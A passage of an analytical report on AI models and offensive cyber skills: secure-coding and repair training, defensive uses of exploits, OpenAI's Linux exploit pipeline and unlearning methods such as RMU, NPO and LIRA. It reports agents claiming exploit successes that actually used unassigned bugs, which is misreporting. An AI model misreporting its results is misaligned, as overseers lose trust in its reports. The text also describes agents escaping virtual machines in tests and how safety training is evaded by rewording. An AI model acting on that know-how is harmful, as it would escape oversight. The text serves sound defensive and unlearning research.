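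*AuraForge* (2026) turned fixes for real vulnerabilities into 679 training tasks in three programming languages, with tests that attack the code a model writes. Training on these tasks improved both the function and the security of the model's code. Much of the attack knowledge is in the tests, and the model has to write code that passes them. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes another way to teach secure coding without exploit writing. It reuses collections of code labelled vulnerable or safe to create programming tasks and to train a second model that judges the answers.

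Somewhat older models often failed to find the flaw in the first place. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) asked models to locate and patch known vulnerabilities, then ran an existing attack to see whether it still worked. In 87.0% of cases, DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no vulnerability, and the GPT models did so in 43.5% to 56.5%. These rates are out of date because current models are much better, but such failures occur before a model would need to consider how the flaw could be exploited.

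Training a model to explain flaws seems to help it repair them. In *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), a small model trained on patches with written reasoning scored 6.94% higher on CodeBLEU than one trained on the patches alone. CodeBLEU measures how closely a patch resembles the reference answer, so the higher score is only indirect evidence that the patches were safer.

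The gains from practising repair are larger and better tested. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, inserted 1,034 vulnerabilities into 80 real C and C++ projects and trained smaller models on successful work by stronger ones. On SEC-bench, which tests repairs to real C and C++ software, the largest trained model's score rose from 58.0% to 72.7%, compared with 74.0% for the model whose work it was trained on. The trained model's score on repairs in Python, JavaScript and Go, which were absent from the training projects, rose only from 12.2% to 14.8%.

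*CVE-Factory* (2026) reports a larger gain from a lower starting score. Training on tasks built from more than 1,000 published vulnerabilities raised Qwen3-32B's score on a test of recent vulnerabilities from 5.29% to 35.79%. The model also solved more tasks in debugging and in training other models, so practice with security problems seems to have improved some general skills.

Reusing notes from earlier repairs has helped less. In *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), a system with such notes fixed 34 of 79 Java vulnerabilities, compared with 14 to 24 for five earlier systems. But the reported gain from the notes themselves was 9.67%, or about three extra fixes.

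### The same model, with and without attacks

None of these studies isolates the effect of attacking. The closest is an experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues in which Claude Haiku 4.5 patched 101 known vulnerabilities under three conditions. In the first, the model wrote a patch in one pass from a description of the flaw. In the second, it also had to produce an input that triggered the flaw and make the patch block that input. In the third, it then attacked its own patched program for up to four rounds, fixing the patch whenever an attack succeeded.

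The researchers scored the patches against attack routes that people had written separately and kept hidden from the model. The official fix blocked only some of these routes.

| Condition | Blocked, of routes the official fix closes (101 flaws) | Blocked, of routes the official fix leaves open (40 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from a description | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a triggering input | 80.9% | 47.1% |
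| With repeated attacks on the patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

In 41% of runs, the model found a way past a patch that had already blocked the original input. Three other models did so in 31% to 47% of runs. Repeated attacks produced a statistically detectable gain on both measures, but the single triggering input did not. In one case, the triggering input made the patch worse because the model fixed the route it had been shown and missed others that the one-pass patch had covered.

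This is good evidence that trying to break a patch makes it more complete, but much weaker evidence that a defender needs to know how to build exploits. The attacks only had to show a forbidden effect, such as a crash or a file in the wrong place, so many were closer to proofs of concept than to exploits in the sense used here. The third condition also cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, against $0.45 for the one-pass patch, and no condition tested whether spending the extra money on careful review without attacks would have helped as much. The model had the same weights throughout, so its knowledge of attacks may have improved the one-pass patches too, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have changed without that knowledge.

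### Whether offensive training carries over

A more direct test would train a model on attacks and then measure its defensive work. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did the first part in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They set up 658 capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, which are hacking puzzles in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text, and collected 486 successful attempts by two existing models. They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 on these attempts. The largest went from solving 22.0% of test puzzles to 31.9%.

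CTF-Dojo's three test sets were all collections of capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. The evaluation did not cover secure coding, patching or ordinary programming, so it can't show whether offensive training helped or harmed any of them. The results also don't isolate the effect of training on exploit development, because 141 of the 274 puzzles behind the training material were about cryptography and only 20 were in the category for exploiting programs.

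The evidence that coding and hacking are separate skills is hard to interpret. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested two software engineering models on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The smaller solved none, and the larger did worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. But the smaller model often failed to follow basic instructions, which suggests that narrow training had damaged it more generally. Both models were also weak by current standards. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's exploitation skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, which suggests that the two skills are linked.

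Even some advocates of teaching AI to hack don't think every defensive model needs the skill. Zhuo, who led the CTF-Dojo work, is also the first author of the 2026 paper calling for offensive agents. Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping these agents in closed, audited test networks and turning their findings into patch suggestions and tests. Separate models that only detect, explain and repair flaws could then be released to the public. Defence would still depend on the agents' attack skill, but the model most programmers use would not need it. The proposal is untested, and it assumes that a defensive model can learn enough from an attacker's results without learning to attack.

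No controlled experiment on models appears to settle the question. A suitable one would train one copy of a model on building exploits, a second on equally difficult debugging, and a third on patching. It would then test all three on secure coding, patching against hidden attack routes, and exploitation. If the exploit-trained copy wrote better patches than the debugging copy, attack practice would have contributed something that ordinary programming practice did not. A developer considering removal would still need to remove exploitation skills from a model and test its patching, because a model that learned to patch partly by attacking might still patch well after losing the ability to attack.

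## Defensive work that consists of writing exploits

Some security workers write exploits as part of their job. Removing exploitation skills from a model would take a tool away from them, even if the model still patched code as well as before. One reply is that most defenders only need a model that can crash a program and patch it, though whether this is enough depends on the job. Such a model could crash and repair the sign-in screen from the earlier example but never take control of it.

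| Job | Who does it | What they produce | How far they must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a reported bug | Maintainers, security staff | A decision to accept or reject the report | A crash or another forbidden effect |
| Bug bounty reports | Outside researchers paid for each flaw | A report that the software's owner can reproduce | Usually a crash, or a full exploit where the programme pays for one |
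| Checking a patch | Developers, testers | Tests that fail before the patch and pass after it | A crash by every route they can think of |
| Writing detection rules | Analysts who watch networks for attacks | Rules that raise an alarm when someone uses a flaw | Usually a triggering input |
| Ranking bugs | Maintainers, company security teams | An order of repair | Exploit primitives or a full exploit when the severity is in doubt |
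| Testing mitigations | Developers of operating systems and browsers | Evidence of what a protection stops | A full exploit |
| Penetration testing | Testers who break in with the owner's permission | An account of how they got in and what they reached | A full exploit, though often a published one |
| Red teaming | Specialists who imitate a particular kind of intruder | An account of what the staff noticed and missed | A full exploit, lateral movement and evasion |

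### How a proof of concept filters out false reports

Suppose somebody tells the maker of the sign-in screen that entering a long name overwrites memory. The person reporting it may be right, or they or their AI model may have misread the code. Checking the claim by reading the code could take an afternoon, but running a proof of concept takes minutes.

1. The reviewer installs the version named in the report on an isolated machine, along with a tool that stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't.
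2. They sign in with an ordinary name. If the screen crashes now, something is wrong with the test machine.
3. They enter the 500 letters from the report. If the screen rejects them and carries on, the reviewer can send the report back and ask for better evidence.
4. If the screen crashes, they compare the place where it stopped with the place the report blames. A crash somewhere else may be a different bug.
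5. They check that a visitor could really have entered that name. Some false reports pass a long name straight to an inner function, when in normal use an earlier check would have rejected it.
6. They add the missing length check and try again. If the crash has gone, the report was probably right about the cause.

The reviewer never needs control of the machine. However, the test is much better at confirming bugs than at ruling them out. When OpenAI's agents searched the Linux kernel in October 2026, they reproduced 1,724 of 2,308 suspected bugs. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, only 3% of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis by the model. That would be about 18 of 584, so most of the others must have been impossible to reproduce for some other reason, perhaps because the test machines lacked the right hardware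 or settings.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, can use the same test, but some contests require more. Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid $20,000 and $70,000 respectively for an exploit that gives an ordinary Linux user full control, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). A researcher whose model produced only a crash could not enter these contests with that work alone.

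The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, is a good example of defence that doesn't need full exploits. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2025, competing AI systems had to find and patch flaws in software written in C or Java. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that the organisers supplied fuzzing harnesses, which feed test inputs into a program, and barred the systems from modifying them. Many of the flaws crashed the program, so a system could easily tell when it had found one. Team Atlanta came first. The runner-up, Buttercup, combined fuzzing with AI and is now free to use.

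The same Hackaday column describes a less successful experiment at the security company ULTRARED, where a researcher had several models attack deliberately vulnerable machines. The models found five flaws, while the company's conventional scanner found nearly 100. The models often demonstrated a flaw without identifying it. Models have improved greatly since then, but an unmistakable signal such as a crash still makes automation easier.

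Many flaws, especially in web applications, never cause a crash, so a rule of stopping at the crash doesn't help with them. For example, if a program lets one customer open another's invoices, opening one of those invoices is both the proof of concept and the attack.

### Checking patches and writing detection rules

Running the original proof of concept again would not have exposed the incomplete patch in plexus-utils, and there are many others like it. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas examined 1,646 open-source vulnerabilities that had needed more than one patch, and 641 of the records involved an incomplete fix (Help Net Security's *Multi-patch vulnerability fixes can leave open source exposed* (2026)). In one, Linux developers had added a size check to the XFS file system, but the code could treat a very large number as a negative one, which passed. The complete fix came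 18 days later. Seven research models for detecting vulnerable code did worse than guessing on such half-finished patches, partly because a patch changes so little of the code. (These were small, specialised models, and current general ones would probably do better.)

Incomplete fixes also seem to be getting more common. Terra Security tracked open-source fixes on GitHub and found that the share reported as broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% in 2026, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’*. Some of the rise may come from more people checking fixes, since Terra also found that fixes for flaws under attack, which get the most attention, were the most likely to turn out broken.

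Testers can find many of these gaps without building a full exploit. Roundcube, a webmail program, had a flaw that let outsiders make its server contact private addresses. Its developers blocked links to those addresses in March 2026 but missed other ways of writing them, and didn't close the gaps until August (Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026)). A tester could find the gaps just by trying other spellings and checking whether the server connected.

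Existing safeguards already interfere with defensive work that involves writing exploits. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a proof of concept for a published vulnerability to check a fix on a system they are authorised to test. OpenAI describes this task as defensive, but the default version of GPT-5.5 blocked the request.

An analyst writing a detection rule for the sign-in screen could flag any name longer than 64 characters and test the rule with the 500 letters. Another rule might flag a sign-in program that suddenly starts running system commands, which is a common sign of a break-in. The analyst can test that rule by running the commands by hand. Most rules don't need a real exploit, but one becomes useful when attackers can disguise their input to get past the rule, or when nobody can predict what traces the attack will leave.

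### What 948 Linux exploits added

False reports were a serious burden on maintainers until recently. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, ended the project's paid bug bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Later that year, Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quoted him as saying that these had been replaced by good reports, so many that the project struggled to keep up. Maintainers in this position need less help rejecting false reports and more help deciding which true ones to deal with first, and a crash often gives them little basis for that decision.

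OpenAI's work on Linux is the largest public example of exploits used for this purpose. The company published it on 4 November 2026 in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published the next day, introduced the model used in the work, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security. The agents looked for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account gain root, or full control of the machine. An attacker needs some access to the machine first, so these flaws do not necessarily let anyone in from the internet.

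According to Help Net Security, one group of agents first picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. Within 12 hours a second group had listed the 2,308 suspected bugs, and triage agents took another 30 hours to reproduce 1,724 of them. Exploit agents then used the most promising bugs to attack machines running a regular distribution with its standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits and 291 proofs of concept that leaked information. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* explains that several exploits often used the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them by the patch that would fix each one and arrived at 948 distinct flaws. Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) that 588 of these were previously unknown.

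OpenAI said that finding bugs had not been the hard part. It needed to know which bugs were real, what security boundary each one crossed, and which the maintainers should see first. Reproducing the bugs showed which were real. For 948 flaws, an agent also used an exploit to go from an ordinary account to root, which showed what boundary the flaw crossed and was a strong reason to give it high priority. The lack of an exploit was a much weaker reason to give a flaw low priority, because the agents had tried only the most promising bugs, and someone else might still be able to exploit a bug that one agent couldn't.

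A working exploit can use a different bug from the one being tested. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 had reached root through a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. Anyone who trusted those results would have rated 20 bugs as severe because of exploits that used other bugs. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw.

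It is less clear how much the exploits helped with repair. The model received the relevant source code for writing patches, along with instructions to run static checks, follow the style of nearby code and look for variants of the same mistake. A programmer could do all of this without an exploit. If an exploit stops working after the patch, that is useful extra evidence that the bug is fixed, but checking that the original crash no longer happens also provides such evidence.

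Ten days after the run began, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main kernel and had patches waiting for another 43. TechRadar points out that the maintainers had fixed those 61 by the time OpenAI finished its analysis, so the fixes can't all be results of OpenAI's reports. OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches by the time it launched the model (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026)). None of these figures shows whether the maintainers would have worked more slowly from crashes alone.

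The maintainers have said little publicly about the exploits themselves. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. On 8 November, writing about AI-assisted fixes in general, he said that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true" (ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*). The Linux community's suggestion that OpenAI send the most serious flaws first is better evidence that ranking mattered.

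### Firefox, and ranking elsewhere

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, tests that reproduced the flaws, and proposed patches, and Mozilla has fixed more than 60. The Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), praised the model for finding serious flaws, suggesting design improvements and helping to ship fixes, but didn't mention exploits.

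ETV Bharat reports that the model identified 30 known Firefox issues that were more severe than earlier reports had said. This result bears more directly on ranking bugs, because a team might otherwise have left these issues for later.

An outside test shows why an exploit can change a severity rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a memory flaw that the model found in a widely used open-source database. A crash would have shown that an attacker could take the database offline. But the model built an exploit that ran code with the database server's privileges, so an attacker might be able to read or change whatever that server could reach.

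Companies often don't need an exploit to decide which patches to install. The security company Tuskira proposes four questions: whether the vulnerable code runs in production, who can reach it, whether there are signs that attackers are already using the flaw, and whether existing defences block the exploit (Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026)). Someone who knows the company's systems can answer the first three, and only the last might require trying the exploit.

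Tuskira also studied 1,596 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software. Anthropic and outside reviewers gave the same severity rating in well over half of cases and were almost always within one level. The model tended to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Ordinary judgement therefore seems good enough for rating many bugs, and exploits are most useful when reviewers disagree.

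### Testing protections and breaking in with permission

The sign-in screen may crash the same way on a computer with strong memory protections as on one with none, so a crash can't show whether the protections work, and someone has to try to bypass them to find out.

OpenAI's Linux work included a test of this kind on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a hardened kernel that gives attackers less code to work with. In 112 hours, the agents built 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, compared with $1,279 each on the ordinary system. This suggests that the hardening did not make each successful exploit much more expensive, which its designers would want to know. The comparison is rough, because the runs differed in size and the agents may have found the easiest flaws first. In a sample of 166 exploits from the main run, the researchers counted 10 techniques that neither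 they nor outside kernel experts had seen before. A mitigation designed around known techniques might not stop these.

OpenAI also tested its own defences. Agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. The company then patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported flaws to vendors. A list of crashes would have identified which programs to fix, but would not have shown that an agent could escape to the host computer.

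Penetration testers need to show a client what an intruder could reach. They can often do this with a weak password, a badly configured server or a published exploit, and a model without exploit-writing skill could still help with much of this work. It would be less useful where the only way in is a flaw with no public exploit. In one trial, the industrial security company Dragos put a model on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing. The model distinguished the plant's control equipment from its ordinary computers and found two unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays, which disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed the settings that determine when a breaker trips.

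Red teams would lose the most, because they need the skills that removal is meant to take away. To test whether a company's staff notice an intruder, they have to move through the network and try to avoid detection as a real intruder would. OpenAI divides its access tiers similarly, with attack simulation in one and code review, malware analysis and incident investigation in the other.

### How many defenders could stop at the crash

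OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives some support to the view that most defenders don't need the strongest exploitation skills. In June 2026, it recommended GPT-5.5 with eased restrictions as the starting point "for most defenders" and reserved OpenAI's more capable and permissive cyber model for specialised work. But ExploitBench had shown that GPT-5.5 could build some exploits, so these defenders still had a model that could do more than trigger a crash.

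GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, doesn't show how defenders would fare with a model that had lost the skill of writing exploits, because it still has that skill. OpenAI reported that in tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and exploit primitives but did not build a complete exploit on its own. The company still expected it to benefit defenders substantially. However, the same model went on to exploit 166 Linux flaws in OpenAI's pipeline.

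Still, the reply is probably right for most people who write and maintain software, because they can use the results of exploits without building any. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a project to help open-source maintainers, security engineers review the findings before the maintainers see them. A maintainer who receives a confirmed flaw, a severity rating and a proposed patch can do the rest of the job with a model that can trigger a crash but can't develop it into an exploit. A company that wants to know whether an intruder could get from its front desk to its payroll server can't rely on results from elsewhere, because the answer depends on its own network and staff.

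## How unlearning is applied to cyber material

A model that can crash a program and patch it, but can't build an exploit, would suit many defenders. Developers can try to make one by unlearning, starting from a model that can already build exploits. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that most unlearning methods add two losses together. A loss is a number that training makes smaller. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set.

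### RMU: disrupting the model's internal processing

The best-known method for cyber material is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Its 1,987 cyber questions, called WMDP-Cyber, are used as a proxy measure of hazardous hacking knowledge.

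A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use as input. RMU makes the activations for hacking text useless to the later layers.

1. Make two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other goes through training.
2. Pick a layer and a random direction, and keep both the same throughout.
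3. Give the training copy a passage from the forget set and measure how far its activations at that layer are from a distant point in the random direction.
4. Give both copies a passage from the retain set and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Adjust the training copy's weights to reduce both distances, and repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

The loss is

*L* = ‖*h*(*x<sub>f</sub>*) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α* · ‖*h*(*x<sub>r</sub>*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x<sub>r</sub>*)‖²

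averaged over all the tokens in the passages, where

- *x<sub>f</sub>* and *x<sub>r</sub>* are tokens from the forget set and the retain set,
- *h* gives the training copy's activations at the chosen layer, and *h*<sub>0</sub> gives the frozen copy's,
- *u* is the random direction, a list of numbers with a total length of 1,
- *c* sets how far out in that direction the target lies,
- *α* sets how much the retain set counts, and
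- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance.

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the target *c*·*u* was (6, 8). If an exploit tutorial gives (1, 2), its squared distance to the target is 5² + 6² = 61. If training has moved the activations for an encyclopaedia sentence by just 0.1, the squared distance is 0.01, and multiplying it by an *α* of 1,200 gives 12. A large *α* therefore makes tiny changes on retained text matter alongside the very large change RMU makes on hacking text.

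A larger *c* pushes the model's activations on hacking text further from anything the later layers can process, but this requires bigger weight changes, which are more likely to disrupt how the model handles other text. A larger *α* protects performance on other text, but if *α* is too large, the model unlearns almost nothing. Li and colleagues tuned both values separately for each model, and the values they found differed widely.

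| Model | Layer | *c* | *α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. Within those layers, it changes only the blocks that process each token separately, where Li and colleagues believe the model encodes knowledge. This saves memory but leaves most of the network unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

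The first version of RMU, called Cut, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Further tests showed that a random direction worked just as well, because Cut's effect came from making the activations much larger. RMU therefore relies on the forget set alone to determine what the model loses, without any analysis of what a novice lacks or what exploitation consists of.

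### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent works on the model's output instead. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, and gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, write the loss as

*L*<sub>GA</sub> = average of log *p*(*y* | *x*)

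where *x* is a prompt from the forget set, *y* is the text the model should stop producing, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to *y* after *x*.

This loss has no lower limit. Reducing a passage's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as reducing it from certainty to one in a thousand, even though at one in a thousand the model has in practice already stopped producing the passage. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after that point, and the model may collapse.

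Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as the model forgets. It compares *p* with *p*<sub>0</sub>, the probability that the original model gave to the same text:

*L*<sub>NPO</sub> = −average of log σ(−*β* · log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*)))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the comparison with the original model counts. Taking the derivative shows that each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by *β* and by the factor

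*p<sup>β</sup>* / (*p<sup>β</sup>* + *p*<sub>0</sub><sup>*β*</sup>)

With *β* = 1, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 once the model gives the passage a ninth of its original probability, so the passage then has much less influence on further training. This usually makes NPO more stable than gradient ascent, but both methods penalise whatever text is in the forget set.

A related method trains the model to prefer a stock reply, such as "I don't know", over the text it is meant to forget. This is close to teaching the model to refuse.

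### LIRA: changing how the model represents a question

Easley and Farquhar (2025) argue that safety training often leaves a model's internal representation of a harmful request almost unchanged and only diverts the answer at the last moment, so an unusually worded request can get past the training. Their method, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (LIRA), instead trains the model to represent the harmful request as if it were a harmless one.

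In its basic form, LIRA takes pairs of harmful and harmless requests and trains the model to answer the harmful one as it would have answered the harmless one. It blocks weight changes that come from processing the answer's tokens, so the model has to learn from how it processes the request. But Easley and Farquhar note that suitable pairs are hard to find for unlearning, because nobody knows exactly what a model without the knowledge would have said. For cyber material, they replaced the pairs with a classifier, a second network that sorts questions into offensive and ordinary ones.

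1. Train the classifier to tell the two kinds of question apart from the model's activations.
2. Freeze the classifier and adjust the model's middle layers so that offensive questions look ordinary to it.
3. At the same time, keep the model's output on ordinary questions close to the original.
4. Retrain the classifier on the altered model and go back to step 2.

The loss for steps 2 and 3 is

*L* = *λ<sub>s</sub>* · average of *s*(*g*(*m*)) + *λ<sub>r</sub>* · average of KL(*f*<sub>0</sub>(*b*) ‖ *f*(*b*))

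where *m* is an offensive question, *g*(*m*) is the model's activations for it, and *s* is the classifier's score, which is high when the question looks offensive. In the second term, *b* is ordinary material, *f*(*b*) is the altered model's next-token probabilities, and *f*<sub>0</sub>(*b*) is the original model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much these probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The two *λ*s set the balance.

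Step 4 is necessary because the model might keep the same information in a form that the old classifier misses. A new classifier may detect it, and the next round can then remove it.

In their main experiment, Easley and Farquhar changed layers 9 to 24 of the 42 layers in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The later layers kept their original weights, so any knowledge stored there may remain, unused. Easley and Farquhar say LIRA is not guaranteed to remove dangerous knowledge and may only stop the model from expressing it.

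LIRA also depends on the question looking offensive, so it suits a question like "How do I get past this memory protection?" better than much of the work described earlier. For example, an attacker or a defender could ask a model to find out why a program crashes, and the model may only approach an exploit after an hour of debugging.

### Building the forget and retain sets

To build their cyber forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for about twenty terms, including "binary exploitation", "exploit mitigation bypass" and "evading detection". They then had Mixtral-8x7B rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive cyber content and kept only those rated 9 or higher. A high rating required enough detail, instructions or code for a reader to carry out an attack, which was meant to exclude general textbook descriptions. They did not train on the WMDP questions themselves because they wanted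 a method that could remove a whole subject by training on a limited sample of it.

The search terms also included "fuzzing tutorial" and "dynamic analysis" (examining a program while it runs). Defenders routinely use both techniques. The rating step may have removed some defensive tutorials, but instructions for fuzzing a program are much the same for attackers and defenders. "Lateral movement" was not a search term, but "red team" and "network tunneling" probably brought in some material about it.

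Li and colleagues collected a cyber retain set using terms such as "data structures", "operating systems" and "web development", but none that covered debugging, patching or secure coding. They didn't use this set for RMU, because the method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Similar text tended to teach the model what RMU was meant to remove. They instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the retain loss in the best-known cyber unlearning experiment protected encyclopaedia prose and very little code. Li and colleagues say that with this retain set, RMU can't precisely separate what to remove from what to keep.

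Easley and Farquhar found both WMDP cyber collections noisy. Many documents were text copies of GitHub pages, with at most three useful sentences among the menus and buttons. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to discard documents unlikely to be useful and write three to five questions and answers from each remaining one. They then used it to remove questions that made no sense alone, such as one asking what "this function" returns. LIRA works on questions, and this process produced clean ones. But short questions and answers leave out much of what makes exploitation a procedure, such as a failed attempt, the crash it causes and the correction that follows.

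Zhu and colleagues avoided collecting documents at all. They gave GPT-4o-mini the name of a subject, such as cybersecurity, and had it

1. list 10 parts of the subject,
2. write 20 points on each part for each of four kinds of reader, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, which makes 800 points, and
3. write five short textbook chapters on each point, which makes 4,000 chapters.

They split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set. On their combined measure of forgetting and general ability, this set did about as well as the one from WMDP. The repeated subdivision produces more varied text than simply asking for chapters on cybersecurity.

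This makes unlearning much easier to try on a new subject, but long textbook sentences are mostly explanation. They can cover what an exploit primitive is and why attackers want one without showing anyone building one. In one comparison, using RMU on a Mistral model, a plain list of key facts from GPT-4o-mini did better than the textbook or the WMDP set. This is evidence that such a list helps remove facts, which is mostly what the multiple-choice questions test, but much weaker evidence that it helps remove the ability to build an exploit.

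### Why a procedure is harder to mark out than a fact

Researchers often test unlearning on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. One answer says that Carmen Montenegro's mother was a waitress and her father was an optometrist. Nearly all the words in this answer repeat the question or are there for grammar, and only the two occupations give new information. If the model can no longer supply them, it has lost the fact.

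Suppose a 200-token script attacks the sign-in screen from the earlier example. It starts the sign-in program, enters an overlong name and checks whether it has gained control.

| Part of the script | Tokens | Where else the same code appears |
|---|---|---|
| Loading libraries and defining functions | 50 | Almost every program |
| Starting the sign-in program, sending it text and reading the reply | 50 | Automated tests |
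| Loops, error handling and printing results | 60 | Almost every program |
| Turning numbers into bytes | 20 | Software for files and networks |
| The length of the name and the values at the end of it | 20 | Nowhere else |

Gradient ascent weights all 200 tokens of the exploit equally, so 90% of the loss comes from the 180 tokens that are ordinary code. A defender's regression test for the same flaw might share nearly all of those 180 tokens and differ only in sending 500 harmless letters.

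A model can partly avoid this problem because how it processes a token depends on the text before it. In principle, it could learn to process a loop normally in a test and badly in an attack. But the script's first 50 tokens come before anything that marks it as an attack, and they may be identical to the start of the test. If the script is in the forget set and the test is in the retain set, training pushes the model in opposite directions on the same tokens in the same context. RMU has the same difficulty because it pushes the activations of every token in the script towards the random target.

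A comparison by Zhu and colleagues may show this effect. One of their forget sets came from CTFTime, a site where capture-the-flag players publish write-ups of the puzzles. After RMU with this set, a Mistral model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 50% to under 5%, compared with 48% after RMU with the WMDP set. The write-ups contain a lot of ordinary scripting and arithmetic, which could explain the damage, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

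The 20 attack-specific tokens also contain little of the skill, because they hold values that suit only one version of one program. The attacker found those values by repeatedly crashing the program and inspecting its memory, but the finished script omits these steps. A model could forget the tokens completely and still be able to work out the values for another program.

### Ways to spare ordinary code

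One remedy is to penalise some tokens more than others. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by how uncertain the model is at that point. Their measure is entropy, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more alternatives. For a passage of *n* tokens, the weight of token *i* is

*w<sub>i</sub>* = *n* · *H<sub>i</sub>* / (*H*<sub>1</sub> + … + *H<sub>n</sub>*)

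where *H<sub>i</sub>* is the entropy at token *i*. The forget loss then becomes the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>* · log *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of token *i* given the text before it.

Suppose the entropy is 0.2 at each of the script's 180 ordinary tokens and 3 at each of the 20 specific ones. The total is 36 + 60 = 96, which gives each ordinary token a weight of about 0.42 and each specific token a weight of 6.25. The ordinary tokens now have 37.5% of the total weight instead of 90%.

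In real scripts, a model can also be unsure about a harmless variable name or the wording of a comment, and it may be almost certain of an attack step that follows mechanically from the one before. Koh and colleagues tested the method on TOFU and WMDP but not on writing code. On WMDP-Cyber, it did no better than plain gradient ascent. Some rival methods pick out nouns or names with a grammar tool for English, which would be of little use on code.

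Another remedy is to fill the retain set with the forget set's nearest neighbours. For the sign-in screen, these would include the defender's test, a debugging session that ends in a patch, and ordinary scripts that start other programs. This protects the right skills, but Li and colleagues found with RMU that text close to the forget set can restore what the model is supposed to lose. A debugging session helps a defender partly because it contains steps an attacker would also take. Close neighbours are more useful in LIRA, because its classifier needs ordinary computing questions to compare with the offensive ones.

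A developer can also adjust the training steps themselves. The gradient of a loss says how the loss responds to small changes in each weight. Let *g<sub>f</sub>* be the gradient of the forget loss and *g<sub>r</sub>* that of the retain loss. If their dot product *g<sub>f</sub>* · *g<sub>r</sub>* is negative, a step that lowers one loss raises the other. A standard correction from multi-task training removes the conflicting part:

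*g<sub>f</sub>*′ = *g<sub>f</sub>* − ((*g<sub>f</sub>* · *g<sub>r</sub>*) / ‖*g<sub>r</sub>*‖²) *g<sub>r</sub>*

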